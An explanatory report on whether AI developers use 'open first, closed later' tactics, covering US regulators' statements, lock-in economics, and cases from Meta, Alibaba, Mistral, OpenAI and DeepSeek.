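# "Open first, closed later" tactics in generative AI competition

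## What did the US competition regulator warn about?

In an open-first, closed-later tactic, a firm uses openness to gain users, data and scale, then restricts access once its customers can no longer leave easily. Some economists call this "open early, closed late". The idea entered the debate about generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) on 29 June 2023, when staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a blog post, *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns* (2023). The FTC enforces federal competition law alongside the Department of Justice. The staff came from its Bureau of Competition, which handles antitrust, and its Office of Technology, a new in-house group of technical experts.

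In two sentences of a long post, the FTC staff warned that experience had shown firms can use such tactics "in ways that undermine long-term competition". In the sequence they described, a firm first offers something as open source, which in software means that anyone may read, change and reuse the code. This draws business, which brings "steady streams of data" and the advantages of scale. The firm then closes its ecosystem, meaning the products, tools and outside developers that have grown up around what it gave away. Customers stay because they face a high switching cost, which is what they would have to spend or give up to move to another supplier, and competitors are shut out.

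The warning depends mainly on lock-in, which occurs when switching suppliers is so difficult or expensive that a customer stays with one that offers worse terms than a rival. Without lock-in, a firm that closes its product loses its users to someone else. The staff assumed that openness can produce lock-in but did not explain how this would happen with an AI model.

### The argument around the warning

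The rest of the post is mainly about three scarce inputs that generative AI needs: data, skilled engineers and computing power. The FTC staff reasoned that whoever controls these inputs may be able to control the markets built on generative AI. Established companies have collected data from their users over many years, and newcomers would struggle to match it, especially in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. Few engineers can build these systems, and powerful employers have a reason to keep them from leaving. Computing power is expensive, and only a handful of cloud companies rent it out at the scale required.

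A developer first trains a base model at great cost, and then it or another firm fine-tunes that model for a particular job, which is far cheaper and sometimes needs only consumer-grade chips. A firm that only wants to fine-tune still needs a base model, and the staff listed three ways to get one: make a deal with a company that owns one, pay to train one, or use a free public one. A firm with neither money nor a willing partner can only take the third route. The size of the barrier posed by computing power would therefore probably depend heavily on how good the public models were compared with the private ones.

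The staff gave image generators as an encouraging example. In 2022, after closed image generators had made major advances, open-source ones appeared and soon overtook the proprietary models that had inspired them. Nearly anyone could then adapt and run an image generator on cheap hardware. The staff also noted that users removed the built-in restrictions and made intimate images of people without their consent. The warning about "open first, closed later" tactics comes directly after this passage, as a second qualification to the staff's praise.

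The staff also described network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it or build on it. A model that has served more users for longer may produce better answers, which attract more users. Companies may also come to depend on one platform, and cloud providers can deepen that dependence by charging high fees to move data out. These points are the closest the post comes to explaining why a firm would give something away to grow, though the staff did not connect them to the two sentences on openness.

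The staff did not name any firm that had opened first and closed later, or any industry in which the "experience" had occurred, and they did not claim that any AI developer had done it. The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected to the post more broadly in *Generating Scrutiny*, arguing that an incumbent's advantage is not illegal and that the agency had not explained how a lead in data, talent or computing would turn into unlawful exclusion of rivals. It added that the pace of investment and new entry suggested that people in the market did not consider entry futile. The first objection is fair, and it also applies to the passage on openness, where the staff gave no test for telling a harmful closure from an ordinary change of business model. The second has less force against that passage, since one would expect many new entrants while firms are still competing to attract users.

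### Two things a developer can close

The word "open" is less clear when applied to AI models than to software. Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt for many uses. Its core is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and fine-tune the model, but cannot tell from them what data it was trained on, and could not repeat the training without that data and a lot of computing power.

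Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), a speech to founders at the start-up investor Y Combinator, that the software definition of open source "does not translate neatly to AI". The agency preferred to speak of open-weights models. An open-weights model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence and whether or not its data and training code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's products or a hosted service. Hosted access is usually through an API, which lets outsiders' software send requests to a model that the owner runs and can restrict.

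A developer can "close" in two ways, and people debating the issue often conflate them. It can withhold the weights of its later models, or it can restrict access to a service it hosts by raising the price, tightening the terms or cutting a customer off.

A start-up that sells a legal research assistant built on someone else's model is a deployer. If it has downloaded the weights and the developer doesn't release its next model openly, the assistant will keep working as before, but rivals with access to the newer model may gradually pull ahead. To keep up, the start-up would have to find another open model or pay for a closed one. If it instead rents the model through an API, it has a problem the same day the owner triples the price or ends the contract.

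The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, drew much the same contrast in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a July 2024 report on open models. Owners of closed models may cut off start-ups that threaten them, and a company that has built its product around one API may have to rebuild it in order to leave. Companies that build on open models keep the weights for good and can change cloud providers easily. ("Easily" is generous. Running a large model takes hardware and skill, and the NTIA itself noted that published weights may bring limited benefits without computing power and other resources.)

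The tactic that FTC staff described in 2023 fits a firm that offers a hosted product alongside its open release better than one that only posts weights for download. The staff wrote that firms "initially use open-source to draw business", which suggests published code or weights, but the sequence they described also includes gaining a steady stream of data. A firm gets that from a hosted service, or from a platform on which others build. A model that someone else downloads and runs on their own machines does not, by default, send anything back to its maker. The NTIA quoted academics who noted that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that developers of closed models collect.

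### Khan, Holyoak and their successors

In the Y Combinator speech on 25 July 2024, a year after the staff post, Khan mostly argued for open weights. Khan said they lower costs for start-ups and free those companies from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". A company building on an open model is less exposed to sudden increases in the price of API access. Khan then set out three difficulties. One was misuse, such as voice cloning for fraud. Another was ownership: firms had used openness to attract developers, grown quickly on network effects and data, and then, once users were locked in, "flip the switch and become closed instead".

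Khan also made a new point, that a developer can publish weights under licence terms that stop others from using the model to compete seriously. The developer can include these terms from the first day, without changing course later, so a model can meet the definition of open-weight and still be of little use to a rival.

Khan went further than the staff by citing the government's lawsuits against Meta (over Facebook) and Google as precedents. Both lawsuits concern companies that ran large platforms, and neither involves the weights of an AI model. Khan recommended open weights as protection against an owner who changes the terms of a hosted service. They do protect a start-up that has already downloaded a model, but the speech leaves a gap because the developer can still keep its next model closed.

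Melissa Holyoak, a Republican commissioner, raised the idea again after the change of administration in *Antitrust and AI* (2025), a keynote speech given in Washington on 3 June 2025. Holyoak used the name "open early/ closed late" and cited testimony that the economist Carl Shapiro gave in 2005. The speech explained more of the economics than either earlier text. Foundation models have high fixed costs, returns that grow with scale and probably network effects, and markets with these features tend to end up with a few firms. Holyoak knew of no company that was making a profit from foundation models alone. Investors would eventually tire of the losses, and the pressure to consolidate would rise. A firm that emerged as dominant, partly because its generous terms had attracted developers, would then have a reason to restrict access or charge more.

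Holyoak said the market was at the time "very clearly in the 'open' phase", citing providers' generous access to their models, their software kits and tutorials for developers, and their cloud integration. A company can offer all of these without releasing its model's weights, and Holyoak's list of competitors included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are closed models, as well as Meta, which had published weights. "Open" here means cheap and welcoming, so a company that sells a closed model through an API could be at the height of its open phase. In Khan's sense of the word, that company has nothing to close, so one official's warning could come true without the other's, even though the two were nearly the same.

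Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, welcomed open models in a September 2025 speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, because they remove a barrier to entry for start-ups. But she said that a truly open-source model must not be "unilaterally maintained by a single vendor" that imposes restrictions. Taken literally, this standard is demanding, because most prominent open-weight models each depend on a single company to train and update them, and that company alone decides whether to release the next one.

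In August 2026, the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the main dangers to competition were in chips, energy and construction, the news site Broadband Breakfast reported in *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to near-weekly releases. Ferguson thus shares the 2023 staff's concern about scarce inputs but not their concern about model developers. His view is consistent with that of Holyoak, who also thought competition was fierce and expected the trouble to come after it faded.

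### The deleted post and the standing of these texts

In autumn 2025 several outlets reported that the FTC had been deleting Khan-era writing on AI. The 2023 warning stayed up, but the FTC removed a later post, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, which its Office of Technology had published on 10 July 2024. An FTC index page saved on 19 July 2025 still listed the post. WIRED broke the story of the removals, and Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which relays WIRED's account, dates this deletion to September 2025, a month after the deletion of two other posts on harm to consumers. A copy of the July 2024 index saved on 25 August 2026 no longer lists the post on open weights, though it still lists another FTC post from that month, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*.

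The 2023 post outlasted it. A copy of its full text dates from 27 April 2026, and the FTC index for June 2023 still listed the post on 29 August 2026.

The deletion is weak evidence of a change in policy on openness. The agency gave no reason for it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts Warning of Threat AI Poses*, which also drew on WIRED. Gizmodo noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encourages companies to release open models and uses the phrase "open weights". Gizmodo also described the deleted post as a case for making AI models open source, which is too simple. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, quoted from the post at an FTC meeting soon after it appeared, and the passages he quoted cover spam and scams as well as innovation and lower costs.

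The posts and speeches are neither binding rules nor findings that anyone broke one. In a footnote to the 2023 post, FTC staff cited a rule on non-compete clauses that the Commission had formally proposed that January, but they had no proposed rule on open-first, closed-later tactics to cite. Khan said that antitrust enforcers were already watching for the tactic, which is a statement about priorities. Holyoak attached a note that the views were personal and not necessarily the Commission's, and told the audience that the FTC enforces competition law and is reluctant to write rules in advance for how firms compete. Under that approach, the agency would wait until a firm had closed something, and then ask whether the way it did so was illegal.

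## How can a company gain by opening a model and closing it later?

A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, so the obvious objection to the FTC staff's warning is that the developer seems to have nothing left to close.

The objection applies mainly to the version already released. The developer can still withhold its next model, tighten the terms of a hosted service, publish later weights under a stricter licence, stop maintaining the software tools around the model and stop providing support. A customer with its own copy can escape the changes to hosting only if it has the hardware to run the model, and many customers do not. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that their employer Verint, which sells customer-service software, often uses models that are proprietary or too large for it to host.

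A downloaded copy of the last open version also protects a customer less as newer models improve. When the developer first closes its model line, the customer loses nothing by keeping the old copy, so the developer has almost no leverage over them. That leverage grows only as fast as the gap between the new models and the old one.

A firm can also profit from openness without closing anything. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) describe how an open release draws people into a company's ecosystem, where it can sell them related products such as hosting. They note that some open models are easy to use only on their maker's own servers. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) likens older or lighter open models to "freemium" products, free basic versions that bring users to a platform. A firm that profits this way has a reason to close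 only if it expects to earn more from customers who stay than it loses from those who leave, which depends on how difficult or expensive it is for them to switch.

### What makes leaving expensive

Prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, do little to stop customers switching models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on others, using 400 questions from a language-reasoning test. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, so the prompts lost most of the benefit of tuning but still largely worked. Results were better on chess puzzles, where *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that transferred prompts raised the average score in 31 of 49 pairs of models and lowered it in 16.

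Testing a replacement model takes more work. Casey and colleagues had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, a closed model nearing retirement, in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven candidates passed Verint's checks on privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability, but two could not reliably produce the output format the product needed. Three assessors graded 146 answers by hand to check how far the team could trust its automatic scoring. The old prompt worked well on the new models, and efforts to adapt it brought no clear gain. Verint chose an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, as its main replacement, expecting lower costs and at least equal quality.

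Verint had to do this work because its supplier was withdrawing the model, which Casey and colleagues say happens about every 12 months with proprietary models. A customer in that position has to pay for testing even if it stays with its supplier, so only the extra cost of leaving locks it in.

Fine-tuning ties a customer to a version of a model more than to a supplier. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In *Heirloom* (2026), the adapter for a model with 1.7 billion weights has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes. A customer that moves to a different base model must normally retrain its adapter or discard it. *Cross-LoRA* (2025), which proposes a way to transfer adapters without the original training data, notes that retraining is often impossible because those data are no longer available.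 Even if the customer stays with the same supplier, *ReLoRA* (2026) explains that an old adapter can perform badly on an updated version of its base model if the update changes internal features on which the task depends. A customer that has tuned heavily therefore has a reason to keep the old weights, which makes it harder for the supplier to sell it a new model.

Staff expertise is harder to measure. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, argue that a deployer's engineers learn how one family of models behaves, where it fails and how best to adapt it, and that some of this knowledge is useless with another family. They cite a project that fine-tuned a model to select headlines. A two-hour run cost about $3 in computing, but the project's researchers rated the implementation effort as high. They did not price the engineers' time, which presumably cost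 more than the computing.

Customers can also come to depend on what a provider connects to its model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the formats in which a model calls outside software, the memory that a provider stores about earlier work, and hosted databases that hold a customer's documents in searchable form. Moving these elsewhere takes work, so switching can become harder even as the price of using a model falls. A provider can create this dependence as easily with an open-weight model as with a closed one. Customers can limit it with routing software, described in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which lets a product send its requests to any of several models. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, commonly use several models at once.

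### Where the usage data goes

A downloaded model need not send any data back to its developer, so the data that FTC staff expected openness to bring must come mainly from hosted services and the developer's own apps. An open release helps the developer collect that data only if it leads people to use them.

Even there the gain may be modest. Vipra and Korinek judged in 2023 that the benefit of learning from users was minor beside economies of scale, the fall in average cost as a developer spreads training costs over more use. Xu and colleagues focus on a different kind of learning, in which the deployer collects feedback from its own users and gets better at adapting the model. The deployer can thus become tied to a model through data that the model's developer never sees.

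### Bargains followed by ripoffs

Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call the basic pattern of lock-in "bargains followed by ripoffs". In their simplest case, two equally efficient firms compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs either firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching firms costs the customer s. In the second period, the rival is willing to sell at cost, c₂, so the firm that already has the customer can charge just under c₂ + s. Both firms expect this, so competition for the customer lowers the first-period price to c₁ − s, which is below cost.

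Over the two periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as if switching had been free, because the later ripoff only offsets the earlier bargain. Farrell and Klemperer therefore warn against inferring a competition problem from customer lock-in alone.

This result can fail, however, because a firm might have to charge a negative price to pass all the later profit to the customer in advance. A developer that gives its model away already charges nothing. It could offer more by adding cloud credits or free engineering help, but it could also spend the expected profit on marketing, which doesn't benefit the customer. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise prices on balance.

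The pattern arises because a firm cannot commit itself to future terms. Contracts often cover only the present, and even one that fixes the price may let the supplier lower quality. Once a customer has built its product around a model, the supplier gains by worsening the terms, even if it didn't plan to at the start. To reassure customers, a supplier can license a second source, another firm that sells the same product and that customers can switch to at no cost. Publishing weights under a permissive licence has much the same effect, because any cloud company may then host the model. This does bind the supplier, but only for the version it has published.

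### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company runs its product on a developer's open-weight model, and the developer then keeps its next model closed and rents it out. A rival offers an equally good model for $40,000 a month, but switching to it would cost the company $600,000, or $25,000 a month over 24 months. The developer can therefore charge up to $65,000 a month before the company would save money by switching.

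The company can also keep using the old weights, which cost $30,000 a month to run. The old model is worth $15,000 a month less to the company than a current one, so this option lowers the most the developer can charge to $45,000 a month. As newer models improve, the gap in value widens and the maximum price rises with it. Once the gap reaches $35,000, the old weights no longer limit the price.

| Monthly value lost by keeping the old model | Equivalent cost of the old weights | Equivalent cost of the rival | Most the developer can charge |
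|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30,000 | $65,000 | $30,000 |
| $15,000 | $45,000 | $65,000 | $45,000 |
| $35,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| $50,000 | $80,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |

These figures apply if the company plans exactly two years ahead, ignores interest, and values a current model at $65,000 a month or more. They also depend on the rival keeping its price fixed and not paying customers to switch, and on the developer being able to set a price for this one customer.

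The ceilings in the table are also calculated as if moving from the old weights to the developer's new model cost nothing, which is doubtful given the evidence on testing and adapters. If that move cost $240,000, or $10,000 a month, every ceiling would drop by $10,000. If it cost $600,000, as much as moving to the rival, the developer could never charge more than the rival's $40,000. However expensive it is to leave, the developer can overcharge only if moving to the rival costs more than moving to its own new model.

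### Why a developer might hold back from the start

The November 2026 version of the paper by Xu and colleagues formally models how open a developer should be when it expects competition. An incumbent developer supplies an AI model to a deployer, which adapts it for its own users. In the first period, the incumbent has no competitor and chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, which ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights. More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adaptation, and people use the product more if it is better. In the second period, an entrant offers another model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between them.

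By then the deployer has experience with the incumbent's model family, which is a reason to stay. But the incumbent's openness has also left behind public tools and knowledge that make the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, which is a reason to leave. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and are as open as they can be, so the deployer stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

where Q₁ is the deployer's effort in the first period, k is how strongly the resulting experience cuts its later costs, and η₁ is the incumbent's openness in the first period.

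The incumbent's best strategy then depends on k. When experience counts for little, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so it opens fully to encourage use, charges the high fee while it can and lets the deployer go. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. When experience counts for more, the incumbent does better with Defend: it keeps the high fee but restricts openness, so that the entrant's model remains costly to adapt. When experience counts for more still, it chooses Dominate. A low fee encourages so much early use that the incumbent can be fairly open and still keep the deployer. With the values in the paper's main illustration, the formulas give the following results, in arbitrary units.

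| Strategy | Range of k | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer's choice in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 (full) | Entrant |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Incumbent |
| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Incumbent |

In Xu and colleagues' model, a law requiring full openness can also reduce total welfare, a result they call an "openness trap". Suppose the law applies to an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate. The deployer will now leave in the second period whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent has no reason to keep its fee low. At k = 0.26, openness rises from 1.41 to 1.5, while the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises only from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. Total welfare, which counts the profits of all three firms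 and the benefit to users, drops by about 3%.

In this illustration, the trap appears only when k is above about 0.257, roughly the top third of the Dominate range. It disappears if even a little of the deployer's experience carries over to the entrant's model. The same law raises welfare under Defend and changes nothing under Harvest.

None of the three strategies is the tactic that the FTC staff described, because the incumbent cannot become less open. Xu and colleagues reason that a developer can't fully withdraw what it has disclosed, so they let openness only stay level or rise between the periods. Under Defend and Dominate it rises, since no third period follows in which a competitor could benefit. The fee never rises, because they study only cases where charging the high fee in the second period would drive the deployer away. Their model therefore explains why a developer might restrict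 openness from the start, but it does not directly show opening followed by closing, and if anything it describes the reverse. It also leaves out self-hosting, so the deployer never has old weights to fall back on.

One could apply the theoretical model to the tactic by supposing that a developer decides anew how much to release with each generation of AI models. If experience came to matter more over time, the developer might move from Harvest to Defend and release less. This is a guess based on the theoretical model, and nobody has derived it from the equations.

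### When closing would bring lasting power

The tactic works only if switching costs are high, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of the traffic on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, at an average of $1.86 per million tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill. Open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs, but OpenRouter makes it technically easy to change models, so many customers may have thought the better model worth the money. The paper also reports that a start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to the much cheaper DeepSeek. Individuals seem even less tied to one model. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 rather tech-savvy users of AI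 chat assistants, 82.4% used at least two.

The tactic requires that both new and existing customers have only weak alternatives. If a firm must charge everyone the same price, a high price earns more from locked-in customers but sends new ones to smaller competitors. Farrell and Klemperer find that large firms in such markets therefore tend to lose share over time, so a developer that closes its model would have some profitable years but not lasting dominance. They make an exception for markets where economies of scale can drive small firms out, and Vipra and Korinek expected scale to matter that much for the most advanced models. However, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, other developers' open-weight models restrain prices because customers could credibly switch to them, even if few do.

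The tactic also works better on customers who did not foresee the closure. Those who expect it can keep their tests and data portable, insist on long-term terms or hold out for a better deal at the start. But foresight does not fully protect them. Customers who expect a low price to rise later are less attracted by it, so firms have less reason to offer one, and Farrell and Klemperer show that this can raise prices overall. In their simplest case, foresight makes no difference because competing firms give customers the later profit in advance anyway. Customers therefore lose most from a surprise closure when the developer had little competition while its model was open and never had to compensate them much for the risk of being locked in.

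## Have AI developers done this?

A developer has used the open-first, closed-later tactic only if openness won it users, it then restricted access, those users could not easily leave, and the change shut out rivals. Keeping its newest model to itself is not enough. Among the large AI developers, Meta comes closest. It meets the first two conditions, but there is little evidence for the other two.

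### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Meta launched its Llama models in February 2023, at first only for approved researchers. In July it widened access with Llama 2, which it offered for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). The licence required companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and it barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve a competing language model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, objected that month that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. Khan later warned about terms of this kind, but they don't count as closing because Meta set them when it released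 Llama 2.

In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made what sounded like a lasting commitment to openness when he wrote, "I believe that open-source is necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Entrepreneur reported that he also said releasing AI openly "doesn't undercut" Meta's revenue, because selling AI is not Meta's business. This reason would no longer apply if Meta started selling AI.

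Meta changed its approach in stages. By June 2025, critics had accused it of letting benchmark answers into the training data of Llama 4. That month, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. In July, Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

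Meta closed its model line on 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. The model ran Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners had API access, an arrangement that Fortune (2026) called "even more proprietary" than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said the same day that it hoped to open-source future versions, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that it planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself under an open-source licence. Three months later Meta began charging developers for access, according to Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).

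On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights. Its licence, Apache 2.0, allows almost any use (Hugging Face, 2026). Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That month, in *Zuckerberg's manifesto*, TechTarget doubted that Meta would keep its broader promises, given its turn to proprietary models earlier in the year.

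Meta did keep this promise about nine weeks later, when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model based on Muse Spark 1.2, on 15 October. Three days earlier, it had launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called "our most capable models to date" (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*). It did not say at the launch whether it would publish their weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). After the Muse Spark Open release, Wang said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg).

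Muse Spark Open is a serious release with 816 billion weights, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven platforms that offered it through an API on the first day. Its licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's, with what Meta described as "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Riley (2026) explained in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their own software. However, their products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months.

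The hosting clause matters most for lock-in because larger cloud companies can offer customers an alternative to Meta's own service only on terms Meta accepts. The $20 million threshold applies even to fairly small hosting businesses, while Llama 2's user threshold affected only a few very large companies.

Openness clearly won Meta users, and many developers built projects on Llama. The releases also gave Meta influence over the wider AI ecosystem, but Fortune (2026) observed in August that rivals earned more by selling access. That weakens the case for lock-in. Llama's users could run their copies without paying Meta or sending it data, and they still can, since Meta's developer site lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models.

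Meta also did not follow the closure with high prices. The engineer Addy Osmani, who collected developers' reactions to Muse Spark, described its pricing as aggressively low. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists Muse Spark 1.2 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, "substantially" below the normal rate, for customers who let Meta train on everything they send and receive. The FTC staff expected openness to bring in this stream of data, but Meta gets it by selling a hosted service cheaply. If Meta is using the tactic at all, these prices belong to its first stage, when a firm is still trying to attract users.

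### Other developers

Alibaba now keeps some of its Qwen models closed. It has published the weights of many others since 2023, including the one that Verint chose to replace Claude 3 Haiku. But according to Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, it increasingly releases models first through its API, and some variants only there. Alibaba still releases open models, and Riley counted Qwen3.8 among them in October 2026. A customer that built on Qwen may find the next version it wants only on Alibaba's servers, but it can keep using its old copy or switch to another Chinese model.

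Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has kept publishing weights but has added a condition to its licence. Alderson reports that the Kimi K2.6 licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the model's name. This gives Moonshot free advertising but does little to keep rivals out.

The French developer Mistral has released both open and closed models almost from the start. It published its first model under Apache 2.0 in September 2023, but withheld the weights of Mistral Large, which it launched five months later. According to Alderson, it has also imposed varying conditions on commercial use. By October 2026 it had released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that Kitson described as a challenge to Chinese dominance of the open-weight sector. Mistral has moved both toward and away from openness,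 so its releases are hard to interpret as a single plan.

OpenAI moved from open to closed models before it had much of a business. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, citing the risk of misuse, then released it that November. GPT-2 drew attention from researchers, but it was free to download and too weak to support many products, so few customers could have depended on it. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API from 2020 and also withheld the weights of its later flagship models. It gained its hundreds of millions of users after this change, with a closed product. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, under the Apache 2.0 license.

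The Chinese developer DeepSeek loosened its licensing. It issued its earlier models under its own licence, which restricted some uses, but released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has almost no restrictions. Alderson treats DeepSeek as the exception to a general tightening.

On 3 August 2026, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, as the developer receiving the most requests on OpenRouter. On 16 August, it raised its list price for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records this as the first such increase for an open model. Judged by timing alone, this is closer than anything Meta has done to the pattern FTC staff described, in which a company gains many users with a cheap, open product and then offers them a worse deal. But other companies can host the weights DeepSeek has published, so customers can avoid the new price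 without changing models.

The most serious refusals to supply have come from developers of closed models. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, while building a competing tool, Claude Code. In September 2026 OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought the company, and cited earlier breaches of its terms by Elon Musk's businesses. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) describes both incidents. Neither developer had published the weights of the models involved, so these cases fit the tactic only in Holyoak's broader sense, where "open" means generous access to a hosted model. In that sense, they come closer to shutting out a rival than any change to an open-weight licence has.

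### Why developers close their models

The need for revenue best explains Meta's timing. Zuckerberg's business case for openness depended on Meta not selling AI, but Meta started selling it in 2026. A company in that position would want to charge for its best model and could still use an older one to attract developers, which is roughly what Meta did in October.

Training costs add to the pressure on developers to close their models. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in 2024 that training a model cost about $100 million and was getting more expensive, Entrepreneur reported. But high costs cannot be the whole explanation, because Moonshot and DeepSeek face them too and still publish strong models.

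Safety is harder to judge as a reason. Before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta gave it extra safety training and tested it against the company's own release thresholds. This fits Wang's mention of security and could explain some of the delay. However, Kitson noted that Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta now does the same with Muse Wonder. OpenAI also gave caution as a reason, backtracking on openness because it was "just not wise", according to Confino's headline.

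Developers may also fear that rivals will copy them. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of how it built the model. This motive seems weaker for Muse Spark Open, since Wang expects Chinese developers to use it and welcomes that, but it could still explain why Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed.

None of these statements shows that Meta or any other developer was already planning to close when it first opened. Zuckerberg's 2024 post suggests Meta was not, though no company would announce such a plan publicly. Since then Meta has closed, promised to reopen, published a small model under generous terms, and then published a large one under tighter terms, which is inconsistent enough to suggest improvisation. The lack of evidence about intent makes "tactic" a questionable word for what Meta did, but it does not settle whether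 closing did harm, because lock-in can happen without a plan.

### Can customers leave?

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, is the most detailed recent case of a customer switching models. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, according to Constantin, citing Bloomberg. Use of its AI agents had jumped after an update in March, and OpenAI and Anthropic charged for that use on top of subscription fees. In August Harvey released its own model, built by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Its margin turned positive after this and other changes to how it used AI.

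Harvey therefore replaced much of what it rented within months. But investors value it at $15.6 billion, and a small start-up might not be able to do the same. The move was also incomplete. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs its Opus model for the hardest tasks, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. And Harvey was leaving closed suppliers because its usage had soared. Its experience shows that a well-funded customer can change models, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when an open developer closes.

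Another start-up, Decagon, has made a similar move and now sends 80% of its customer queries through its own models. On OpenRouter, closed models handled about 80% of traffic in mid-2025, but eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures traffic and the other counts models, and OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch easily. Even so, a change this large in about a year would be surprising if most of those customers were locked in.

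A survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 50% used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. A team that already uses both has less to build if a supplier changes its terms. But open models made it into live products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about the difficulties of open models, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs, 23% named the complexity of deployment and 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Many customers could find an adequate open model but struggle to run it themselves, which would leave them relying on a hosting company.

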